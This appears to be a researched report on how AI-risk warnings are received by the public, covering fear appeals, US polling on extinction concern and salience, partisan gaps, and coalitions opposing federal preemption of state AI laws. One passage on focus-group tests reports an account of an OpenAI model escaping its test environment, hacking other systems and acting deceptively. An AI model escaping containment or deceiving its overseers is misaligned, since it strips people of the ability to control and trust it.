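### Fear, and what to do about it

Warnings about catastrophe are fear appeals, messages that describe a danger in order to persuade people. James Dillard, who has studied fear appeals for 40 years, explains in Social Science Space's *COVID Suggests that Fear Itself Not Sufficient for Health Messaging* (2022) that a good one frightens people by describing the danger, then calms them by offering a remedy. His research suggests that a message fails unless fear both rises and falls. People have to believe that the danger is serious and relevant to them,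 that the remedy works, and that they can carry it out. Someone who accepts the danger but sees no workable remedy may deal with the fear instead, by denying the danger or avoiding the subject.

AI extinction is a hard case for this theory. A smoker can respond to a warning by quitting, but someone who reads a leaflet about AI can't stop a company from training a model, and writing to her representative may seem inadequate to the threat. A longer list of harms could help, because some of them have remedies that people can picture, such as age checks for chatbots. But it could also leave readers unsure what the campaign wants. Five harms may call for an audit of hiring tools, a deepfake law, help for people who lose their jobs, age checks, and safety tests for new models, and a reader is unlikely to press for all five. This would be less of a problem if one remedy addressed several of the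 harms, as requiring companies to report serious incidents might.

Even a hopeful message can reduce support among some audiences. In *Threatening Messages in Climate Change Communication*, Scharks (2016) showed Americans frightening climate advertisements. Some right-leaning respondents became angry, argued back and lowered their support for climate policy. In a second experiment, adding the message that everyone could solve the problem together made right-leaning respondents less supportive.

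Dillard thinks fear appeals work on most people most of the time, but warns that the experiments mostly compare them with a weak message or no message. The results may not carry over to warnings about AI, because AI companies can afford to answer with messages of their own.

### Tests of AI messages

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and report that present risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they want the public to demand regulation of AI. They take extinction seriously themselves, so the result at least does not favour their own concern.

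The paper gives three psychological reasons for this: people avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage poorly with dangers that have no link to their own lives. The first reason doesn't fit the paper's best example well. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, then rose in late August 2025 after news stories about suicides linked to chatbots. Those stories were also about death, but unlike the earlier events, they involved a loss any parent could imagine, which fits the third reason much better.

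A long message about extinction alone can still persuade people who choose to hear it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on a talk and discussion at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among 89 people who answered the same questions before and after, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised it and 20% lowered it. The study had no comparison group, and an audience with a starting median of 50% is not typical. But the newcomers' answers are weak evidence against the suggestion by Trippenbach and colleagues that much of the population may be incapable of engaging with the idea.

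Only one recent test put present and catastrophic harms in the same message. The American research firm Engagious ran focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they were responding. The script began with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, went on to catastrophe, and finished with six policies.

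The researchers expected familiar harms to make the catastrophic ones more credible, but in the first round this was not enough. The script cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, the researchers replaced these warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had never heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

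Engagious calls the combined story compelling for both sexes and both ideologies. That may be right, but every group heard a combined story, so the test can't show whether including present harms helped. The second script also differed from the first in other ways, including an open admission that the subject sounds like science fiction. The firm doesn't report the number of participants or name a sponsor. The results do suggest that a real incident involving loss of control persuaded people of that danger better than a list of other harms had.

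### Support without attention

Participants in the first round backed all six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government tests of AI systems, a switch to turn a system off in a crisis, and more local say over data centres. A campaign that wants only those laws therefore doesn't have to frighten anyone about extinction to win agreement.

People can support a policy without paying attention to the risk behind it. Suppose 45 in 100 voters support a bill that requires companies to test whether they can keep control of their models. Adding protections for children might raise that to 60. If the 15 new supporters care only about the children, the bill's sponsor could drop the testing rule in a late compromise without losing any of them. Support in the bundling experiments on climate policy doesn't show attention to the climate either, since a person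 who wants affordable housing can support a package without thinking about the climate.

Belief in the risk doesn't guarantee attention. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought AI likely to cause human extinction. Nearly all of that 27% left AI out of their top two issues. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public ranks an issue low, lobbyists and officials mostly decide what happens. If so, a popular bundle of measures could still fail, or pass without its most contested part.

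No published trial seems to have compared AI warnings about extinction, present harms, and both by randomly assigning people to read one of them. Such a trial would not be especially hard to run. It would need two versions of the combined warning, one that adds present harms to the full text on extinction and one that shortens that text to make room for them, as a leaflet of fixed length must. With a group that reads something unrelated, that makes five groups. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between any two groups, the trial would need about 1,570 people in each. That is nearly 8,000 in all, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited across their three studies.

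It would be most useful to question readers a week after they saw the warning. Researchers could ask them to name dangers from AI without a prompt, then ask how likely they thought loss of control was, and only then ask about laws. If readers of the combined warning supported more laws but named loss of control less often than readers of the narrow one, the added harms would have increased support for the policies but weakened the warning about loss of control.

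## What do people fear about AI, and how high do they rank it?

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73% of Americans in September 2026 were concerned that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". When Gallup asked that month for the most important problem facing the country, only 1% gave an answer about computers or technology. The results are compatible because the first measures concern and the second measures salience. Together they suggest that a broader message would achieve little if it only made more people worried, since most Americans already say they are worried but hardly any put AI ahead of other problems.

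### The polls of autumn 2026

In the Quinnipiac poll, 38% were very concerned about human survival, 35% were somewhat concerned, and 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The pollsters also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Humans worried 52% more, and AI agents 33%, even though the poll followed a run of warnings about rogue AI agents, which should have favoured the other answer. The Bulletin and the Lancet commission, which both warn mainly about misuse, are closer to public opinion on this question than campaigners who warn about loss of control. But "harm to humanity" could mean anything from fraud to an engineered plague, so the 52% are not all afraid of a catastrophe.

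Other polls that autumn found similar unease. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a September poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. In October, 64% of respondents to a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research said AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The October figure doesn't show what people fear, since someone worried about her job and someone worried about extinction could both give that answer.

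Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys from that year and found that all of them showed more negative than positive views of AI. The size of the gap depended on which answers people could choose. In June, Pew asked 3,488 adults how AI in daily life made them feel. 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer, equally concerned and excited. In March, Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults whether AI would do more good or more harm in their daily lives, and 34% said more good and 55% more harm.

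Quinnipiac repeated that last question in September and got nearly the same result, with 34% expecting more good and 53% more harm. The share expecting more harm should have risen if the warnings about rogue agents had made people more worried about everyday harms, and fallen if the warnings had distracted people from those harms. Two polls can't rule out a small effect in either direction, but they show no sign of a large one.

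### How 73% becomes 1%

The share of Americans who appear to fear extinction from AI depends heavily on the question. The 73% were concerned about something AI "could potentially" do. Pollsters get lower figures when they ask what AI will do or how likely extinction is, and lower still when people have to choose between threats. In June, YouGov (2025) asked how concerned people were that AI will end the human race. In August, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 citizens to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. The table also uses the 2026 voter poll that Jain reported for the magazine The Argument.

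| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | They are concerned that AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% |
| The Express Tribune, September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | About two-thirds |
| YouGov, June 2025 | They are concerned that AI will end the human race | 43% |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% |
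| YouGov, August 2025 | AI is one of the three likeliest causes of extinction | 16% |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | AI is one of their top two issues | 6% |
| Gallup, September 2026 | Computers or technology are the country's most important problem | 1% |

The polls were taken at different times, so some of the variation could be real change. But question wording already made a large difference in 2023. That August, WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reported that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. The radio station credited the poll to YouGov and did not name a sponsor. In April, only 46% of Americans were concerned that AI will end the human race. The gap between that 46% and Quinnipiac's 73% is mostly due to the different questions, rather than a rise in fear.

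### AI on the public agenda

Gallup's category for computers and technology, the closest it has to one for AI, stayed at or below 1% in every month from November 2025 to September 2026, according to its monthly table and an earlier one in Gallup (2026). In July it was below 0.5%, which in Gallup (2026)'s sample of 1,200 adults is fewer than six people.

| Problem named, 2026 | March | June | September |
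|---|---|---|---|
| All economic problems | 32% | 36% | 31% |
| Government and poor leadership | 28% | 26% | 30% |
| Cost of living | 10% | 14% | 13% |
| Immigration | 14% | 9% | 10% |
| War in the Middle East | 5% | 4% | 7% |
| War in general | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| Unemployment and jobs | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Environment and climate change | Below 0.5% | 1% | 1% |
| Computers and technology | Below 0.5% | Below 0.5% | 1% |

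Respondents could name more than one problem, so AI only had to come to mind to be counted, even among people more worried about the cost of living. Climate change was named no more often than AI, despite decades of campaigning and far greater public familiarity. War was named more often, but most of those mentions referred to a war that was happening at the time.

Little worry about AI is probably hidden in other categories. Unemployment is the most likely one, but only 3% of Americans named it as a top problem in June, for any reason. That same month, 71% told Pew Research Center (2026) that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. Most people seem to regard AI's effect on jobs much as they regard extinction, as a danger they expect but don't think about much.

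Polls with a fixed list of issues can miss concern about AI. In December 2025, Echelon Insights (2025) asked respondents to pick the biggest issue from a list of 15. Cost of living got 26% and climate change 2%, but AI was not among the choices.

Congressional staff also think AI ranks low among voters' concerns. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staff in April which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterm elections. Of those surveyed, 93% named inflation and 6% named "artificial intelligence/data centers". Staff may be wrong about voters, but their beliefs affect what legislators work on.

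Forecasters expect Gallup's figure to rise. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 96 forecasters answered the question *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology*. Their combined estimate of Gallup's figure for January 2028 was 11.7%, roughly level with immigration in September 2026. One factor listed against such a rise was that technology had stayed below 0.5% through three years of rapid progress.

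### Who puts AI first?

The Argument's poll suggests that the few people who rank AI highly are not mainly those who fear extinction. Of all voters, 27% thought AI extinction likely and 6% ranked AI among their top two issues, but only about 2% did both. If fear of extinction had no bearing on how people rank AI, the overlap would be 27% of that 6%, or 1.6%. The difference between 1.6% and 2% is too small to mean much after rounding.

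About two-thirds of the voters who put AI in their top two did not think it likely to cause extinction. They presumably had other reasons, such as jobs, children or data centres. This gives some support for broadening the category, because voters currently seem to list AI because of present harms. The risk is that a legislator could do everything these voters wanted without considering loss of control.

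Jain argued that the danger remains theoretical to people until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. Most voters in the poll opposed banning automation in every industry except software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Jain compared this to abortion, where polls did not show how badly ending Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. The comparison fits present harms better than extinction, because people can't change their priorities after seeing the effects of extinction.

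### Did the fears rise together?

According to Our World in Data, comparable long-run data on opinions about AI is rare, and YouGov is one of the few pollsters to repeat its questions. YouGov first asked how concerned people were that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" on 3 April 2023, when 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov (2023)). That November, 43% of 1,989 adults were concerned (YouGov (2023)). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% of 1,110 adults in late 2024. Other repeated questions cover present harms, including one on jobs from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) and several that YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 citizens that spring.

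| Concern, with the pollster | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% April, 43% November | 36% November–December | 37% March, 43% June | – |
| AI's effects on society will be negative (YouGov) | – | 34% December | 40% March, 47% June | 46% April |
| AI will cost me my job, hours or pay (YouGov, workers) | 35% July | 35% March, 34% August | 35% June | 36% April |
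| AI will make my job obsolete (Quinnipiac University Poll, workers) | 24% May | – | 21% April | 30% March |
| AI will mean fewer jobs in the US (Pew Research Center) | – | 64% | – | 71% June |

Concerns about AI rose together most clearly between March and June 2025. Concern about extinction rose by six points, and the shares of people who were very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology, loss of human creativity and less face-to-face contact each rose by five. With margins of error of about four points, any one of these increases could be partly due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain them all.

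Worry about one's own job did not rise consistently alongside other fears about AI, so "present harms" is too broad a category to have one trend. YouGov's figure for job worry hardly moved in nearly three years, though Quinnipiac's rose by nine points between 2025 and 2026. The share of workers who expected AI to reduce jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, while fear of extinction was rising, but was back up to 41% by April 2026.

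The joint rise fits spillover and a common cause equally well. Someone alarmed by a convincing deepfake might start to wonder what else AI could do, including ending humanity. Better models and more frequent incidents would also give people new reasons to worry about both deepfakes and extinction, even if neither worry affected the other. The difference would matter to campaigners because talking about deepfakes should make people more worried about extinction only if there is spillover.

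The dip in 2024 is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the common-cause explanation. Models improved considerably that year, yet concern about extinction was seven points lower at the end of the year than in November 2023. News may have affected concern more than capability did. YouGov first asked its question days after the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, when such warnings were widespread, and concern fell as they became less prominent. The September 2026 polls also followed prominent warnings, so some of the concern they recorded may fade too.

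Researchers would need to survey the same people several times to tell the explanations apart. Spillover would look more likely if the people who grew more worried about deepfakes were the ones who later grew more worried about extinction, even among people who followed similar news. YouGov surveys different people each time, so its data can't show this.

The panel itself is also a problem. Roser left YouGov-style polls out of the comparison of five surveys because anyone can join an opt-in online panel, and the results can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew found 3% when it put the question to randomly recruited people. Such errors matter less for a trend than for a single figure if they stay about the same size over time.

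### Do the same people hold both fears?

Published totals give only a range for how many people share both concerns. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were concerned about survival and 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life. These add up to 126%, so at least 26% of respondents must have said both, and at most 53% did.

In April 2023, according to YouGov, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. But in June 2025, 51% of weekly users thought AI's effect on society would be positive, and only 27% thought it would be negative. Many frequent users apparently find AI useful and also find the idea of a catastrophe believable, perhaps because they have seen what AI can do. Adding present harms to a warning about catastrophe might not make it more convincing to them.

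Concern also varied with age. In 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about human extinction from AI, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over. Concern about nuclear weapons did not vary with age, so the gap was not simply due to young people worrying more about every danger.

In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, which publishes studies of psychology and decision-making, asked the same people to rate 16 AI concerns. Demographic characteristics explained only 8% of the variation in how concerned people were overall. The study therefore gives little reason to think that extinction and present harms worry two distinct sections of the public. Showing whether the same individuals hold both fears would require the correlations between the individual ratings.

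### Questions that broaden the threat

Polls on the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement show how people respond to a warning that groups extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In July 2023, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that wants AI regulated, had YouGov ask 1,001 US voters whether they agreed with the statement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 70% agreed. In 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed when their student association asked them. At the 2026 Harvard book talk, 93% of the audience agreed before the talk began.

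The audience's answer is unsurprising because they had chosen to attend a talk about AI extinction. The gap between voters and students is harder to explain, though the students may have been more sceptical of sweeping statements or more optimistic about AI. The two groups differed by 30 points on identical wording, so the 70% can't be treated as the natural level of support for the idea.

Agreement with the statement also doesn't show how people rank AI, because someone who considers it "a" global priority could say the same of a dozen other risks. In August 2025, YouGov made people choose by letting them pick only three likely causes of extinction. Nuclear war got 55%, climate change 34%, pandemics 26%, an asteroid 22% and AI 16%. Of the three threats in the Center's statement, AI came last, 10 percentage points behind pandemics.

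None of the three surveys tested how the phrase about pandemics and nuclear war affects agreement. A pollster could test this by omitting the phrase for a random half of the sample. The phrase might raise agreement by grouping AI with threats people already take seriously, or lower it by reminding people of threats they find more believable.

People can be less concerned about a broad category than about a single threat within it. In an April 2023 YouGov poll of 1,000 citizens, 43% were concerned about the human race ending from any cause. YouGov then asked about specific causes, and 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone worried about nuclear extinction is worried about extinction. YouGov attributes the inconsistency to the conjunction fallacy, in which a specific story seems more likely than the general claim that includes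 it.

Something similar seems to happen with technology. In a later YouGov survey, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. That is no higher than the 43% who had said this of AI alone in June 2025, even though the broader category also includes nuclear weapons. The same people were much more likely to be concerned about technology's effects on misinformation (84%), privacy (83%) and children's development (79%). A campaign that warns of "technological catastrophe" may therefore worry people less than one that names nuclear weapons, a virus or an AI system. This is a reason to avoid vague umbrella terms, but it does not apply to a warning that names several threats.

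The wording of a question does not always change the answers much. YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57% when the question included no arguments, 61% when it quoted the fears in the open letter, and 60% when it also included the critics' reply.

### Britain and the rest of the world

Comparable figures from outside the United States are scarce. In September 2026, after a week of warnings about AI, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported rising worry in Britain too, so American politics alone does not explain the worry in the United States.

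Gallup surveyed about 1,000 people aged 15 or over in each of 107 countries between March and October 2025. Gallup's *The World’s Most Important Problem* (2026) found that the economy, work, governance and safety topped the list of national problems. The United States was unusual in naming politics first. Only eight other countries did, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). Politics may therefore leave less room for AI in the United States than it does elsewhere, though people in countries preoccupied with work and prices are unlikely to be thinking about extinction from AI either.

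### A party gap opens

Until the middle of 2025, Democrats and Republicans were about equally concerned about AI. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found them one point apart that June, and Clearer Thinking found no significant effect of politics on overall concern in October. A year later, they had moved apart. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that this worry has risen 19 points among liberals since 2023 and has barely changed among conservatives. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on an Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September, shows a wide political gap in how serious people think the risks are.

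| Date | View | Democrats or liberals | Republicans or conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov, by ideology) | 42% | 45% |
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | 51% | 50% |
| August 2025 | AI is among the likeliest causes of extinction (YouGov) | 12% | 18% |
| June 2026 | More concerned than excited about AI (Roser, from Pew) | 56% | 49% |
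| September 2026 | AI's risks are "very serious" (YouGov) | 53% | 29% |
| September 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov, by ideology) | 61% | 44% |

The August 2025 row shows the opposite pattern, probably because respondents could pick at most three items. Climate change was the pick of 56% of Democrats but only 12% of Republicans, which left Democrats with fewer picks for AI. A poll that limits choices and lists climate change alongside AI can therefore understate Democrats' fear of AI, even if worrying about climate change doesn't reduce that fear.

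The gap between liberals and conservatives complicates the common-cause explanation, because better models and more incidents reached both groups but only liberals became more afraid of extinction. Pew also found in 2026 that Democrats had become more worried than Republicans about AI's effect on jobs, so both fears are now stronger on the left. One possible cause is partisan reaction to the Trump administration, which has promoted AI and loosened federal safety policy. This may have made liberals more suspicious of AI and conservatives more tolerant of it. If so, the two fears could rise together among liberals without either causing the other.

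This is bad news for a campaign that wants laws to last through changes of government, and adding harms that mainly concern one party could make it worse. But opinions about what to do are not yet firmly divided by party. In July 2026, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy.

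## What have coalitions across present and catastrophic AI harms achieved?

On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from President Trump's budget bill. The ban's opponents included trade unions, evangelicals, civil rights groups and people who fear that AI will end humanity. Alliances like this matter more now that Republicans and Democrats have begun to differ in how much they worry about AI. But the senators who voted to remove the ban talked mostly about children, deepfakes and states' rights, so it is unclear how the victory affected public attention to advanced AI risk.

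### Agreeing on a law without agreeing on why

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) argue that AI campaigners should deliberately cooperate on laws they support for different reasons. They borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. In such an agreement, two groups set aside a dispute about principles when they are unlikely to settle it soon and a practical problem can't wait. Stix and Maas credit these agreements with making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

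Stix and Maas give disinformation as one example. One person may want a law against AI-made falsehoods to protect the next election, and another may want it because a confused society will handle more powerful AI badly. The two can support the same bill without discussing extinction. Stix and Maas see similar opportunities in military AI, in norms about publishing dangerous research, and in limits on tools that governments or companies could use to manipulate people.

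They also argue that nanotechnology researchers missed a chance to get politicians to engage with the technology when they quarrelled in public in the early 2000s. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missiles, by contrast, kept to a few concrete goals they agreed on and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting such weapons. These cases suggest that cooperation can help, but the United States and the Soviet Union had their own reasons to sign that treaty.

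Stix and Maas acknowledge two weaknesses in their proposal. An agreement that skips the underlying dispute can break down without warning when a new question arises. It can also be too vague to commit anyone to anything, as with a statement that developers should be responsible. They recommend agreeing on something as specific as a certification scheme with named safety tests. The New Delhi summit declaration, agreed by 87 countries, is an example of an agreement without that specificity.

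### Small harms that add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, makes a bolder case that the two camps could agree on reasons as well as laws. Most warnings about AI extinction describe what Kasirzadeh calls a decisive catastrophe, such as a superintelligent system taking over. An accumulative catastrophe would instead build up from smaller harms that weaken society until it can't recover from a further shock.

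In Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have destroyed trust, and governments watch everyone. An AI-driven cyber-attack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and nobody believes official information. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

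Suppose a society can recover from any shock up to size 10, and the cyber-attack has size 6. The society would recover. But if unemployment and distrust had already reduced its capacity to 5, it would not survive the same attack, even though no single harm came close to destroying it.

If Kasirzadeh is right, a campaigner against disinformation is already working on existential risk. But the argument covers only harms that are "critically significant" to society as a whole, and Kasirzadeh leaves open how to identify them, so it doesn't show that every present harm belongs in a warning about catastrophe. The hardest step to defend is the one from collapse to permanent collapse, since people rebuilt after past civilisations fell. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, which explains why a disaster would spread but not why nobody could recover from it.

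Even on this account, the two kinds of catastrophe need different remedies, and a government could build either without the other. For decisive catastrophes, Kasirzadeh proposes central control of advanced AI development, similar to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative ones, Kasirzadeh proposes a network of regulators that watch their own sectors and share signs of trouble, as financial regulators do.

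### Why some people would rather stay apart

In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe the complaints that people working on present AI harms and people working on catastrophe have about each other. They think the picture of two camps is partly a caricature, but that one disagreement is real. One side thinks people will eventually build AI agents they can't control, while the other thinks this is very unlikely or impossible in the foreseeable future. Most disputes about money and urgency follow from that disagreement. To someone who expects loss of control, fixing a biased hiring tool can look pointless when a much larger disaster is coming.

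Distrust of AI companies makes cooperation harder. People who think talk of extinction serves the companies, as Nature's editors did, will see an alliance with extinction campaigners as helping the industry, especially if it leads to rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Personal grievances also get in the way. Some researchers say their employers punished them for raising present harms, and tensions are high enough that Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references to protect individuals.

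Naming present harms in a warning does not necessarily remove this distrust. The 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause gathered more than 30,000 signatures and mentioned propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control. Researchers who worked on present harms still attacked it for dwelling on speculative dangers.

Yet both camps think technology companies usually fail to take ethics and responsibility seriously, and they support many of the same policies. A campaign against something the companies want should therefore be easier to form than a campaign for a new institution. The danger for each camp is that legislators will win over the other with concessions, as nearly happened in the Senate.

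### How the ban on state laws lost

The ban on state AI enforcement passed the House before most people had noticed it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, said she would have voted against the whole bill if she had known the ban was in it. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes opposition that ranged from the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. CalMatters (2025) adds the Teamsters union, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* counts 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. By contrast, the ban was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

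The opponents wanted to protect different things.

| Opponent of the ban | What they stressed |
|---|---|
| Maria Cantwell, Democratic senator | State laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving vehicles |
| Marsha Blackburn, Republican senator | Children, creative artists and conservative groups |
| Angela Paxton, Republican state senator in Texas | A Texas law protecting children |
| 17 Republican governors | The power of states to protect their citizens |
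| Marjorie Taylor Greene | States' rights, and not knowing what AI will be able to do in ten years |
| Steve Bannon | The folly of leaving technology companies unregulated for a decade |

Cantwell's reasons come from the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, and Blackburn's from the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2025). Greene's remark about the next ten years is the only entry close to a worry about advanced AI. People who feared catastrophe were part of the campaign, but the politicians whose votes and letters counted mostly gave other reasons, several of which, such as states' rights, had little to do with AI.

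Senators opposed the ban less strongly than the margin suggests. Republicans held 53 seats and could lose only three of their own votes, with the vice-president breaking a tie. Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson had rebelled, so Blackburn's defection was enough to defeat the ban. Once it lacked the votes to pass, nearly everyone voted to strike it, even Ted Cruz, its main champion. A handful of conservative senators decided the outcome. The best argument that the coalition's breadth mattered is that an appeal about children or states' rights probably had a better chance with them than one about superintelligence.

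The coalition also nearly split. Two days before the vote, Blackburn agreed with Cruz to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws, including ones to protect children online. The deal would have given child safety campaigners much of what they wanted, but states could not have acted on catastrophic risk until 2030. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticized the compromise because it "still outright bans anything that would help where it counts". Its author thought Blackburn was worried about the wrong dangers but right to object to a ban with no federal law in its place. Bannon and others protested to Blackburn's office, and the deal collapsed.

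### The fight since then

In November 2025 House Republican leaders considered trying again to ban state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, according to Alvarez (2025) in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. They dropped the plan after more opposition. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the groups opposing the ban, was by then campaigning on children's safety, crime, national security and "long-term frontier-model risks" together.

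After failing to block state AI laws through Congress, the administration turned to its own powers. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes both moves and an objection from Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, that only Congress can override state laws. States have kept legislating on AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

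The coalition faced a harder test in June 2026, because the next proposal offered audits of AI companies in return for a freeze on state laws. The Great American AI Act was a 269-page draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The freeze could have overridden three states' laws on advanced AI, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

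Both camps objected to that bargain, though someone who cared only about catastrophe might have accepted it. They didn't have to agree on a better draft to oppose this one. Unions and consumer advocates opposed the freeze, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about advanced AI. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the critics included Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which works on both immediate and existential dangers, and the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of large technology companies.

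The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced next, was more likely to divide them. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors and regulate businesses that use AI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the blocked duties as rules on catastrophic risk from the most advanced AI. So the bill would leave most state laws on present harms alone but restrict state laws on the risks that extinction campaigners care about.

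But the bill would also let a federal official restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. Whether that is worth losing stricter state laws depends on how much one trusts the federal government to use the power. In November Trahan proposed letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one, which would mostly remove the trade-off if that change survives.

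By early December 2026, Congress had passed neither a ban on state AI laws nor a law on advanced AI. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from the two parties disagreed about how far a safety bill should go. House Democrats were divided between compromise and sweeping regulation, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). At a Washington debate that month, a Utah legislator, an industry representative and Butler still disagreed about who should make the rules, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

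It is easier for a coalition to agree on blocking a bill than on passing one. Parents, unions and safety researchers can all oppose a bill even if each group objects to a different provision, but to pass one they have to agree on every provision. The record since July 2025 fits this pattern well, which is a reason to be cautious about treating the 99 to 1 vote as a model for winning new laws.

### A wide membership with a single demand

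In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. More than 100,000 people have signed the statement, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Bannon, Prince Harry, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

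The statement made a single demand, a ban, and gave several reasons for it. Its introduction mentioned economic obsolescence, lost freedom and dignity, national security and possible extinction. This is close to what Stix and Maas recommended. It also avoids the problem with the Blackburn deal, because all the reasons support the same ban and a legislator can't satisfy half the signatories by exempting child safety laws.

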